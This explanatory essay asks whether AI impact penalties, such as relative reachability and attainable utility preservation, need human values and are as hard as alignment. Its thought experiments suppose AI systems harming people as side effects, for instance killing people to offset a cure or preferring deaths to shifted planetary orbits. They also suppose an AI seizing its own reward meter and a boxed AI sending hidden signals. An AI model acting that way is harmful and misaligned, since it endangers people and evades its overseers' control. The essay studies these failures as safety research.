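# The argument that low impact is value-laden and as hard as alignment itself

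## What an impact penalty is and what "value-laden" means

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI system's reward that grows with how much the system changes the world while doing its task. AI safety researchers have proposed such penalties since about 2012, hoping to make capable systems safe without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want. Critics argue that nobody can say which changes matter without already knowing what people want, so an impact penalty avoids little or none of the work of solving alignment.

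Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a box from the far side of a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the box quickly, so it goes straight through the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem of side effects with almost exactly this example. A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not ask for. The robot breaks the vase without malfunctioning, because its reward leaves out the vase. This gives the vase a value of zero, so saving even one second is worth breaking it.

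### Why a general penalty looked like a shortcut

If the owner penalises the robot for breaking the vase, the robot can still short an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every such disruption in advance.

The list gets longer as the system gets more capable, because added power opens up harms that the list does not yet cover. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a very powerful AI with the goal of curing one person's cancer. Killing her and destroying all her cells would satisfy that goal, so the designers add a clause against killing. Then they need a clause against imprisoning people, and another against reducing their happiness or free will.

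Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split an agent's reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of its environment. The gaps fall in the second part, which has to cover everything else that could go wrong. Someone who builds a robot to fetch boxes has thought about boxes but not about most of those other things. The paper connects this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research, which is that a system reasoning about an action has to know both what the action changes and the far larger set of things it does not change.

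Penalising change in general avoids the list by relying on a guess that disruption will more often hurt than help, because people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Amodei and colleagues made this guess explicitly, and Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the missing part of the reward. The same penalty might also work for many machines, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

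Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an impact penalty to do much more. An AI with the goal "make paperclips" and no limits might use the whole Earth to make them. They argued that with a working impact penalty, it would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone, even though nobody had fixed its goal. Keeping a cleaning robot away from a vase is a much more modest aim than holding a superintelligence to a few paperclips, and some of the later disagreement probably comes from people having different aims in mind.

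### The general form

Most of the technical work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its environment at that moment, and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given the state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

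With these terms, nearly all the proposals fit one formula:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The task reward is whatever the designer wrote down for the job. The baseline state is the state of the world against which the agent's impact is measured. The deviation measure, d, is a rule that turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline state into a number. The penalty strength, λ, sets how much that number weighs against the task. (Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for it, and Krakovna and colleagues write β.)

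Suppose the direct route through the vase earns the robot 10, while the detour earns 9 because it takes longer. A broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, and λ is 3. The direct route then yields 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour yields 9, so the robot goes around. Now suppose someone asks the robot for an omelette, also worth 10, and the broken eggs also count as a deviation of 1. Making the omelette yields 7 and refusing yields 0, so the robot breaks the eggs.

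Krakovna and colleagues use the examples of a vase and an omelette. Their formula contains no information about which breakage the owner intended, and separates the two cases by how much reward the agent would give up to avoid each one. Avoiding the vase means giving up 1 and avoiding the eggs means giving up 10, so any λ between 1 and 10 gives the right answer in both cases. The range might not be this wide for a real, very capable agent.

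This is also why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would protect the vase, but it would also stop the agent from making the omelette, however much the owner wanted one.

But the example depended on somebody deciding that a broken vase counts as 1, that broken eggs count the same, and that the air the robot stirred up while crossing the room counts as 0. In a real system, these decisions are part of the baseline and the deviation measure.

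To compare baselines, suppose the robot started at ten o'clock and it is now five past. In those five minutes, a child has eaten an apple from the bowl on the table.

- The starting-state baseline is the room as it stood at ten, with the apple still in the bowl.
- The initial inaction baseline is the room as it would be at five past if the robot had done nothing since ten. The apple is gone, because the child would have eaten it anyway.
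- The stepwise inaction baseline is the room as it would be now if the robot had acted just as it did up to the last step and then done nothing for that one step. The agent faces a new comparison after each action.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline similar to initial inaction, in which the AI never came on. They suggest sending the "on" signal through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that this world has a definite probability. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from a world in which the agent is on and does nothing, since an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. Each of these baselines gives an agent bad incentives in some situation.

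The simplest deviation measure is a distance between two descriptions of the world, but the result depends heavily on the description. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is always changing if the description records the position of the blades but never changes if it records only that the fan is on. Later measures instead compare what the agent is able to do. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can reach less easily than it could from the baseline, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises any change, up or down, in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

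### How the idea developed

The formula more or less dates from 2012, when Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *The mathematics of reduced impact* on the forum LessWrong. He imagined a "master" AI that may only write the code for a second AI. A chance event then either lets the code through or erases it. The master has a goal with an upper limit, such as making up to a thousand paperclips, and it incurs a penalty that depends on how much the future differs between the two cases. Armstrong asked for help with the mathematics, and commenters raised serious objections. He returned to the idea in further posts over the next few years.

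His paper with Benjamin Levinstein is dated 2015 but went online in 2017, and later writers usually cite it as a 2017 paper. By 2017, Amodei and colleagues had listed side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, which gave the topic a more everyday setting than an out-of-control AI that makes paperclips.

The first concrete algorithms followed in 2018. Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind released the first version of relative reachability in June, and Alex Turner proposed AUP the same year, building partly on their measure. He published AUP with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2020, and a second paper that year extended it from small test worlds to more complex ones. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues reviewed the field and found unsolved problems in choosing the baseline, the deviation measure and λ, but still called impact penalties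 promising.

### What "value-laden" means

*Value-laden*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a category, quantity or fact as value-laden when an agent could not reliably work it out without a lot of complicated information about what humans want.

The entry's main example is a cure for cancer that should have no important side effects. If the cure raised the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably wouldn't matter much. If it raised her serotonin by 5% and her emotional state changed a good deal, most people would call that important. The two changes look alike as chemistry, and an AI could predict both perfectly without getting any closer to knowing which one people would mind. The word "poison" raises the same problem. Biology can determine what vodka does to the body, but it can't settle the disagreement over whether vodka is a poison.

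So getting better at science does not remove the difficulty, and training examples may not remove it either. The entry imagines programmers who train an AI on the category "person" and never think to include a cryonically frozen brain. On many natural measures, a frozen brain is more like a rock than a living human, so an AI that has learned the simplest category that fits its examples would probably classify it with rocks. People who want the brain treated with care rely on considerations that the examples didn't cover.

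The entry calls "important impact" and "bad impact" value-laden, but suggests that plain "impact" might not be. The set of effects that humans care about has an irregular boundary that takes a long message to describe. A larger set that includes all of those effects, plus many that nobody cares about, might have a smooth boundary and a short description. The entry compares this to libraries: one that holds every possible book contains less information than one that holds a single book. Anyone who says that low impact is itself value-laden is therefore also claiming that the larger, simpler set either doesn't exist or isn't useful.

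Turner adopted Arbital's definition in 2018, when he listed properties that a good impact measure should have. One was that the measure should be value-agnostic, meaning that it uses no information about human values. His example of a value-agnostic measure was the share of initially accessible states that remain accessible. His example of a value-laden measure was a neural network that takes two states and outputs how much "bad change" has happened between them.

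His main reason was that an impact penalty is useful as insurance in case the effort to teach an AI human values fails, and a penalty built from that effort is likely to fail with it. Turner has since stopped endorsing the list as a whole. In a comment under Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that it should no longer be the main guide for this work. The concern that both would fail together does not depend on the rest of the list.

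### Three claims that often run together

An impact measure can be neither value-agnostic nor value-laden. Under Arbital's definition, a value-laden measure needs a lot of complicated information about human values, but a measure might need only a little, such as a short list of things to leave alone. People who say that impact measures "need human values" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on how much of this information they think a measure needs.

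In its mildest sense, calling impact value-laden means that a workable measure needs some information about what people care about. Lindner and colleagues make roughly this claim about existing methods, arguing that current deviation measures still require the designer to specify a notion of value. If they are right, there is no hope of a fully value-agnostic measure, and an impact penalty offers less protection than Turner wanted. How much less depends on how much information the measure uses and how likely the designers are to get it wrong.

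A much stronger claim is that a workable measure needs full knowledge of human values, because any gap in that knowledge could let a capable agent do serious harm that counts as low impact. A single measure that was safe with only partial knowledge of human values would refute this claim but not the milder one.

Another claim is that the problem is as hard as alignment itself, which people in the field call "value-alignment complete" or "VA-complete". Turner's 2018 list contains a short argument for a version of it. If someone had a robust measure of how bad a change is, one that also showed which direction is good, they could flip its sign. An agent that maximised the result would be aligned, so whoever built the measure would already have solved alignment.

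The argument works only if the measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones. If it records only the size of a change, flipping its sign produces an agent that makes the largest changes it can, which does not solve alignment. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* also questions the general claim. It accepts that "impact on literally everything cared about" is complex and value-laden, but suggests that some much simpler quantity might be an upper bound on it.

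Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Finding human judgements in the set-up of a successful experiment would support the mildest claim, but it would be very little evidence of whether the problem is as hard as alignment. Similarly, a proof that measuring impact is easier than alignment would not show that anyone can do it without information about values.

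## The case that low impact cannot be defined without human values

Most of the support for these claims comes from thought experiments in which a sensible-looking penalty gives an AI a reason to do something terrible. The earliest ones rely on the fact that people usually want a task done for its consequences.

### Consequences that people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines telling a powerful AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If the cure works, patients notice that they feel well, hospitals lose income, and the world's population grows larger than it would have been. These are very large changes compared with a world in which the AI never acted (the initial inaction baseline), so the impact penalty gives the AI a reason to prevent them. It could kill as many people as the cure saves to keep the death rate unchanged.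 If the task is to paint every car pink, the AI has a reason to interfere with people's eyesight so that they don't notice the new colour.

The obvious repair, exempting whatever follows from completing the task, would also exempt harmful effects. In Yudkowsky's counterexample, the pink paint consists of nanomachines, microscopic machines that can build copies of themselves. After turning the cars pink, the paint keeps copying itself and eats some bystanders. The exemption covers this harm as well as the owners seeing pink cars, because both follow from the finished job.

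Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A useful task has consequences that people want or don't mind, and some of these are large.
2. If the penalty counts these consequences, the AI has a reason to prevent them.
3. If the penalty exempts everything that follows from the task, it also exempts any disaster that follows from the task.
4. So the penalty has to exempt some consequences and count others, and what separates them is whether people find them acceptable.

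If this is right, designers need information about human values to separate low-impact actions from high-impact ones, and low impact loses the simplicity that made it an attractive target.

Step 4 is the weakest, because there might be another way to draw the line. Yudkowsky considered a penalty that exempts the consequences most ways of doing the task have in common and counts the unusual ones. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead to people seeing a pink car, while only a few lead to paint that spreads.

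He then raised a problem with this idea. When an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant, people want it to release as little radiation as possible, not just a typical amount. If most ways of shutting down the plant leak a little, the rule exempts the leak. It is also unclear how to count "ways". There may be far more possible designs for self-copying paint than for ordinary paint, which would make the dangerous kind typical.

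The physical size of a consequence also does not determine whether it should count against the AI. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a consequence that should not count is a lower chance that some other, hostile AI consumes many galaxies. This is vastly bigger than a radiation leak, which should count. He thought that sorting such cases with a general measure would be difficult but might be possible, and he also made the best-known argument for the other side, that low impact may have a simple core.

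The most direct reply is that designers can list the consequences they want. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that people often have a much clearer idea of the good they want from an AI than of the harm it might do, so they design loopholes that permit particular large effects. Yudkowsky suggests a similar approach as a fallback, in which the designers allow patients to feel healthier and more people to be alive and using resources, and the AI minimises all other effects.

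A list like this contains human values, so the argument does support the claim that a workable measure needs some information about them. But the list for one task is very short compared with everything people care about, so the argument gives little reason to think that a measure needs full knowledge of human values, let alone that building one is as hard as alignment. This reply gets weaker as tasks get bigger. A cure for cancer would also change pensions, family sizes and probably elections, and an AI that minimised unlisted effects would try to prevent any of these changes that its designers forgot to list.

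Lindner and colleagues suggest identifying the wanted consequences with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, instead of a list. Whatever the completed goal causes is a consequence of the task, and the agent may not interfere with it. This might separate the two kinds of paint, because people notice the car for its pink colour, while the nanomachines would spread whatever their colour. However, this works only if the graph records colour and material separately, and somebody has to decide what the graph records. Lindner and colleagues also say they do not know how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal state.

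### Which effects are large

The next argument would apply even if nobody had to exempt anything. In 2021 Armstrong discussed Yudkowsky's test case, in which an AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. Nobody can currently make such strawberries, so an AI that could would have to be very powerful.

Armstrong's first premise is that a powerful AI that is not confined cannot avoid affecting the world. It may order supplies, and people will behave differently because they know it exists. Chaotic systems such as the weather also amplify small disturbances. The AI's designers want to keep its impact from being large or dangerous. His second premise is that what counts as "large" and "dangerous" depends on what people care about.

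He supports the second premise with an example. In it, an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison, so an AI that minimised displaced mass would accept everyone's death if this helped it restore the orbits.

All living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is 15 trillion times as much. If impact is mass multiplied by the distance it moves, shifting the Earth by one metre counts as much as carrying every living person about 15 billion kilometres, more than three times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

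Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that designers have to specify a "value domain", meaning the features of the world that matter to people, even if the AI describes the world in terms of ordinary large objects instead of kilograms or atoms. They use Armstrong's example, which they call the "orbit imbalance problem". Planets are ordinary large objects too, so the coarser description still includes their orbits and gives no reason to rank human lives above them.

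Armstrong adds a case in which the AI has no neutral option. The AI might copy the strawberry by building a machine that can make almost anything. It would then have to decide who, if anyone, may use the machine. Giving it to one government would be an enormous change, and withholding it from everyone might be too. An instruction to keep impact small doesn't help much here unless it specifies which change matters more.

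Armstrong had made a more formal version of the argument in early 2019, in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. He imagines an AI that its makers call low-impact because it can only answer questions by choosing one of four outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The makers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

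Suppose an AI can either turn on a yellow light in a particular room during a particular hour or start a war. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, and one such function gives an enormous negative score to any yellow light in that room during that hour. Under this function, starting the war is the low-impact choice. The function is absurd, but it is possible, so no AI can have a low impact according to every possible utility function. Somebody has to choose which functions count, and the reason to exclude this one is that no human values outcomes this way.

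He applies the same reasoning to measures based on irreversibility. Every action is physically irreversible in some respect, since even a robot crossing a room permanently changes the air currents. So a measure that protects only the vase already includes a judgement about which changes matter.

A third example of Armstrong's holds the physical size of the effect fixed. A robot takes a short cut past a swimming pool and knocks a bucket of water into it. People probably don't care if this is ordinary water, but they do if it is special water that somebody needed. Krakovna described this example on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, and said she wasn't sure how much she liked it. But she agreed that it was "probably not possible" to build an impact measure that was both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. This is a significant concession,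 because Krakovna led the work on relative reachability and had reason to want a value-agnostic measure to work.

These examples give good support to the claim that a workable measure needs some information about human values. To conclude that it needs information about all of them, Armstrong must also assume that a very capable AI will keep running into comparisons like the one between lives and orbits. One crude fact, that people matter more than the positions of planets, is enough to settle the orbit example, but it doesn't settle who should get the machine.

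Armstrong seems to have moved between these positions. In 2019 he wrote that finding the right utility functions for a low-impact AI was "strictly easier" than writing down everything that people value. His reason was that people who disagree about politics and morality still agree that a robot should spare the vase and ignore the air currents. In the 2021 discussion, he said that an AI that could safely make a cup of tea with no other constraints on it would have to know so much about human preferences that it might as well be fully aligned. Both statements can be true if the low-impact problem is only slightly easier, but he didn't estimate the gap, and his 2019 reason suggests it is fairly big.

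Turner proposes measuring changes in the agent's abilities instead of changes in matter. Under AUP, a slow drift in the orbits over a billion years would count for little because it hardly affects those abilities, whereas gaining the power to kill everyone changes them a great deal. Shah replies that Armstrong's argument proves very little, because any advanced AI will contain some information about human values anyway.

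### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with an everyday example that uses the standard formula. An AI runs a chemical plant that can make the same product through different reactions, each producing different waste. Its reward is proportional to how much it produces. To limit the plant's effect on its surroundings, the designers subtract a penalty proportional to the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant is not running.

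In this example with invented numbers, two reactions each make enough product in a day to earn a reward of 10. One also releases 1 kilogram of poison, and the other releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram released, the total reward is 10 − λ for the poison reaction, 10 − 5λ for the oxygen reaction, and 0 if the AI switches the plant off.

| λ | Poison reaction | Oxygen reaction | Plant off | What the AI chooses |
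|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Poison |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | Poison |
| 3 | 7 | −5 | 0 | Poison |
| 12 | −2 | −50 | 0 | Plant off |

The AI never chooses the oxygen reaction, because 10 − 5λ is greater than 10 − λ only if λ is negative, and a negative λ would reward making waste. As the designers raise λ from a small value, the AI keeps releasing poison until λ passes 10, and then it shuts the plant down.

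A suitable λ existed for the vase and the omelette, but none exists for the plant, because λ multiplies the mass of both wastes. Changing λ changes how much production the AI gives up to release less waste, but the penalty for the kilogram of poison is always one fifth of the penalty for the oxygen.

The penalty can even do harm. Suppose the oxygen reaction earns 12 and the poison reaction earns 10. With no penalty, the AI chooses the oxygen reaction, and nobody gets poisoned. Once λ rises above 0.5, the AI switches to the poison reaction. At λ = 1, for example, the oxygen reaction is worth 12 − 5 = 7 and the poison reaction is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

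This is a problem for the guess by Amodei and colleagues that side effects are negative on average. Even if the guess were right about the average waste product, the AI would still release poison, because it picks whichever reaction has the highest score, and the score doesn't account for which of the lighter wastes are dangerous.

Designers can fix the example by weighting the wastes. If each kilogram of poison counts as 100 and each kilogram of oxygen counts as 0, the oxygen reaction earns its full 10 at any λ, and the poison reaction always earns less. These weights are information about what harms people, so the example supports the claim that a measure needs some information of this kind. For this plant, a short table of toxic substances would be enough, and that is much less information than a full account of what people value.

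Lindner and colleagues make a slightly stronger argument. They point out that AUP and similar measures let designers express such weights through the measure's goals. But the designers would have to choose goals that stand in well enough for human preferences in every state the agent might reach, and they could repeat the mistakes they made when writing the original reward. If "well enough" meant "perfectly", designing the penalty would require full knowledge of human values. Lindner and colleagues don't say how much error a measure could tolerate, and I doubt a thought experiment could settle this.

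Critics also object that a general impact penalty discourages unexpected benefits. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would count this as impact and push against it. This is a fair objection to the penalty's usefulness, but an AI that passes up this chance hasn't made anyone less safe than before.

The simplest reply to the main example is that nobody proposes measuring impact by mass. A measure based on what remains possible might distinguish the two wastes without a table of toxins, since a poisoned river rules out many things that a little extra oxygen doesn't. In practice, that depends on whether poisoning the river affects any of the states or goals the measure includes.

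### Whether a penalty makes the problem smaller

The arguments so far are about what goes into the measure. In April 2019 Turner asked LessWrong readers for their best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. One reply, from a contributor called Vaniver, was about how the measure fits with the rest of the system.

Vaniver argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if each part can be solved independently. An impact penalty divides the work into a task reward and an impact measure, which different people can write. According to Vaniver, this split doesn't simplify the problem, because an AI that scores highly on the task and low on impact behaves well only if both scores are right.

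Someone asked why getting the impact measure right wouldn't be enough. Vaniver answered that if the task reward greatly overvalues some option, the AI will accept a large, correctly measured impact penalty to get an even larger gain that isn't real.

Suppose λ is 3 and the impact measure correctly scores wrecking the house at 1,000. The penalty is then 3,000, which is more than enough to deter a robot that gets a reward of about 10 for fetching a box. But if a mistake in the reward makes a shortcut that wrecks the house worth 5,000, the robot takes it, even though the impact measure contains no error.

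This also makes λ hard to choose. Turner and his co-authors, quoted by Lindner and colleagues, loosely describe λ as expressing how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. So the designer has to know something about the reward's mistakes to set the penalty that is supposed to protect against them. If the designer sets a huge λ to be safe, the AI does nothing.

A good reply to Vaniver is to cap the task reward, as Armstrong did in 2012 with his AI that makes up to a thousand paperclips. If the robot's total reward can never exceed 10, a penalty of 3,000 will outweigh anything it could gain from a mistake in the reward. The designer can set the cap without any information about human values. This removes much of the dependence that worried Vaniver, provided the impact measure gives a high number to every disaster.

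Vaniver concludes that solving impact measurement separately brings nobody closer to solving alignment, not that the measure itself must contain human values. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that the two are equally hard. Two problems can depend on each other and still both be easier than alignment. Vaniver also thought that research on impact measures was worth doing. Relative reachability, for example, had made it clear how much human judgement goes into describing the world before anyone can compare two states of it. Researchers might learn something by asking people how different two situations are, instead of the usual question of which is better.

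Another participant in the discussion came closer to the claim that impact measurement is as hard as alignment. Running any important computer program releases heat, which changes the weather, and it changes when people do things, so that different couples meet and have different children. A measure therefore has to describe the world in nearly the way that people do when they judge how good it is. Teaching an AI that description might take as much human input as value learning, which means training a system to work out what people want. Designers who had collected that much input could use it for value learning directly and drop the impact measure. The commenter called this an impression rather than a belief. The argument depends on how much input the description needs, and nobody in the discussion had an estimate of that.

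In her AXRP interview, Krakovna granted that an impact measure that has to learn human preferences may be no easier to build than value learning in general, though she said she was not very certain about this. She thought such a measure might still be useful even if it doesn't reduce the total amount of work, because a reward with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to inspect and understand than one in which everything is mixed together.

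Turner, who defended impact measures, made the most explicit statement that part of this problem is as hard as alignment. While discussing AUP, he wrote that picking out only the bad side effects seemed "value alignment complete". This fits his argument about flipping the sign of such a measure.

Turner's remark and the chemical plant example together make a stronger argument than either does alone. The example suggests that a satisfactory penalty must distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones, and the remark suggests that doing this is as hard as alignment. If both claims are right, designing a satisfactory penalty is as hard as alignment.

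The problem with the argument is that its two halves require different amounts of precision. The plant's designers only need a measure that ranks poison as worse than oxygen, while Turner's argument is about a measure that ranks everything correctly. Turner noticed this difference, and added that an approximate measure might give reasonable outcomes for less effort than a perfect one.

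## The case that a general measure can do without human values

Yudkowsky's examples of pink cars and a cancer cure count against any simple measure of impact, but he also saw a way designers might get a safe measure without teaching an AI what people value. They would replace a complicated quantity with a simpler one that is always at least as large.

### Putting a bound on what people care about

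Let H be the total effect of a plan on everything that humans care about. Calculating H requires a lot of information about people, such as which of two hormone changes a cancer patient would mind. Suppose somebody finds another quantity, E, that covers roughly every change big enough to be worth modelling and is never smaller than H. If designers keep E below some small number, H stays below it too, and nobody has to calculate H.

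E would count both hormones, so an AI limited by E would avoid disturbing either. This makes the AI more cautious than necessary but doesn't hurt the patient. False alarms about harmless changes are acceptable as long as the measure never misses a harmful one.

Naiff and Goel give a reason to think that E could be fairly crude. A measure can include things that nobody cares about for their own sake, as long as a big change in them always comes with a big change in something people do care about. For example, most people would call the disappearance of the Moon a large impact, mainly because of its effects on Earth. Designers could therefore include the Moon without settling how much anyone values it.

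The hard part is stopping E from being enormous for every plan. Arbital's page on safe impact measures requires that no plan that destroys a lot of value counts as low impact, and that some plans do count as low impact. Counting the particles a plan affects fails the second requirement. A one-gram object on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so even a sneeze affects every atom in the Moon, and eventually atoms in distant galaxies.

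Adding up how far each atom moves doesn't help either, because the weather can amplify one sneeze into a very large total shift. A superintelligent AI that calculated either number would get a huge result whether it was painting a car or starting a war.

Arbital's rough candidate for E is the impact on all causal processes worth modelling at a large scale. This excludes a sneeze's gravitational pull on distant galaxies, which nobody would model for any purpose. It doesn't obviously exclude the drift in the planets' orbits in Armstrong's example, where an AI prefers killing everyone to leaving the orbits slightly wrong.

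But that AI kills everyone only because its measure adds all the changes together, so a large change in the orbits can outweigh the deaths. If the designers capped each kind of change separately, a plan that killed everyone would exceed the cap on changes to the population, whatever its effect on the orbits. The AI might then find that no plan satisfies every cap and do nothing, which would make it useless but not lethal. The designers would still need to include population, or something that tracks it, among the kinds of change they cap.

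The Arbital page supports the idea with a thought experiment about aliens whose minds work very differently from ours and who are also trying to build an AI that avoids big effects. It seems easy to imagine them inventing a measure that humans would consider safe too. They wouldn't have used any information about human values, so the measure wouldn't need any. The page concludes that a safe impact measure doesn't seem to need the kind of information about values that would make it as hard as alignment.

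This is only an intuition, and it probably depends on which aliens people imagine. Aliens who need energy, materials and freedom to act would want to prevent many of the same disasters as humans. Aliens who cared only about keeping yellow lights out of one room, as in Armstrong's other example, might build a measure that covers only that room. A defender can reply that those aliens would not be measuring big effects in general. But the critics argue that "big effects in general" has no meaning until somebody says what matters, so the thought experiment is unlikely to persuade them.

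Arbital also describes a design by Armstrong that allows one wanted effect without anyone having to list its consequences. An AI that answers questions sits in a sealed box with a single output channel. The channel usually carries the AI's answer, but has a small chance of carrying the output of a random noise generator instead. The AI must give an answer with some required property and, subject to that, minimise the difference between the world where it sent the answer and the world where the noise generator sent the same one.

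Whatever people do after reading the answer happens in both worlds, so it cancels out. If the AI secretly sends a radio signal out of the box, this happens in only one of them, so it counts as impact. The design separates wanted effects from side effects by the route they take, which requires no information about values. However, as with the self-copying pink paint, any harm the answer causes also cancels out. If the answer is a recipe for a plague, the penalty does nothing to discourage the AI from sending it.

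### Turner's reply about standards of evidence

Turner thinks people conclude too quickly that a safety property requires human values. He made this point in reply to Matthew Barnett, who had argued that inner alignment requires them. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue the objective its designers trained it on, including in situations that never came up in training.

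Barnett's example was an AI that learns to land a spacecraft on pads that are all painted red and surrounded by flags. When the AI later sees a red crater with no flags, its training does not determine whether the paint or the flags make something a landing pad. People would choose the flags, and Barnett concluded that the AI needs to know something about people's preferences. For this reason, he rejected an argument much like Arbital's, in which aliens solve inner alignment for their own very different goals.

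Turner replied that even if one definition of a property requires information about values, designers may be able to get the same behaviour in another way. An instruction to avoid everything people dislike seems to need a list of those things. But Turner thought that building an AI that only does small things shouldn't require a complete description of human values, even though people tend to describe that goal in terms of what they dislike.

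He suggested checking whether the same reasoning would also show that the "easy problem of wireheading" requires human values. An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal. For example, a cleaning robot that tries to get the highest possible reading on a reward meter would do best by seizing the meter and setting it to the maximum. The easy problem is to remove the robot's reason for doing this. Giving it a goal that people endorse is a separate, harder problem.

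The easy problem can be solved without human values. The designers can make the robot judge each plan by applying its present goal to the outcome it predicts, instead of by predicting what the meter will read. If its goal is a clean floor, it predicts that tampering with the meter would leave the floor dirty and gives that plan a low score. The same solution works for any goal, including one that no human shares. Someone could argue that the robot still needs human values, because only people's preferences make cleaning the floor a legitimate way to raise the reading and tampering an illegitimate one, but this solution doesn't use that distinction.

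The comparison is a good reason to distrust quick arguments of this kind, but only a working alternative would show that they are wrong about impact. Turner thought AUP was one, although with limits. He guessed, with low confidence, that a measure can have only two of three properties: it allows large effects, it doesn't need designers to supply a description of the world, and it assumes little or nothing about human values. He expected AUP to have the last two and to allow small good effects.

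### Relative reachability

Both of the main constructions measure changes in what the agent is able to do. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ if the agent goes from x to y by the best policy

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance doesn't matter, and every state the agent can be sure of reaching has a reachability of 1.

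The simplest penalty based on this is 1 − R(actual state; baseline state), which is larger when it's harder for the agent to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done one thing that it can't undo, this penalty is already at its maximum of 1. A robot that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state instead of only the baseline:

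d(actual, baseline) = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

For each state, the formula measures how much reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline. It counts any gain as 0.

Suppose a room contains two vases, γ is 1, and the robot's position doesn't matter. There are four possible states: both vases are intact, only the left one is, only the right one is, or neither is. In the baseline both are intact, and the robot can reach all four states because it can break either vase, both or neither. If it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, so the penalty is 0.75.

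This calculation doesn't assume that vases are valuable. Breaking one adds to the penalty only because the robot can't repair it. If it could, the penalty with γ = 1 would be 0.

In general, breaking *k* vases in a room like this gives a penalty of 1 − (½)ᵏ. More damage always gets a larger penalty, which fixes the problem with the simplest penalty, but breaking a hundred vases is penalized less than twice as much as breaking one. This happens because every state has the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues mention that designers could weight some states more heavily and learn the weights from human feedback, but then the measure would use information about human values.

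### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing a reward as a game with several rounds. The designers write a reward, the agent acts on it, the designers correct their mistakes, and the agent acts again. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine in the first round, correcting its reward won't repair the machine. So the agent should stay able to pursue the correct reward, even though nobody knows yet what that is.

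Turner and his coauthors propose that an agent should preserve its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals, because this will often preserve its ability to achieve the correct one. Abilities that seem unrelated often change together. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In an AXRP interview, Turner described an agent that could be basically unaware of the true human goal and "still come out on top in a sense".

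The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of that goal the agent could achieve if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

scale(s) = the sum over all auxiliary goals of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

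total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each change counts, not its direction. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 0.9 and 0.8 to the agent if it does nothing. The scale is their sum, 1.7.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Total change | Change ÷ 1.7 | Counting losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
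| Break the vase | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gain resources | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
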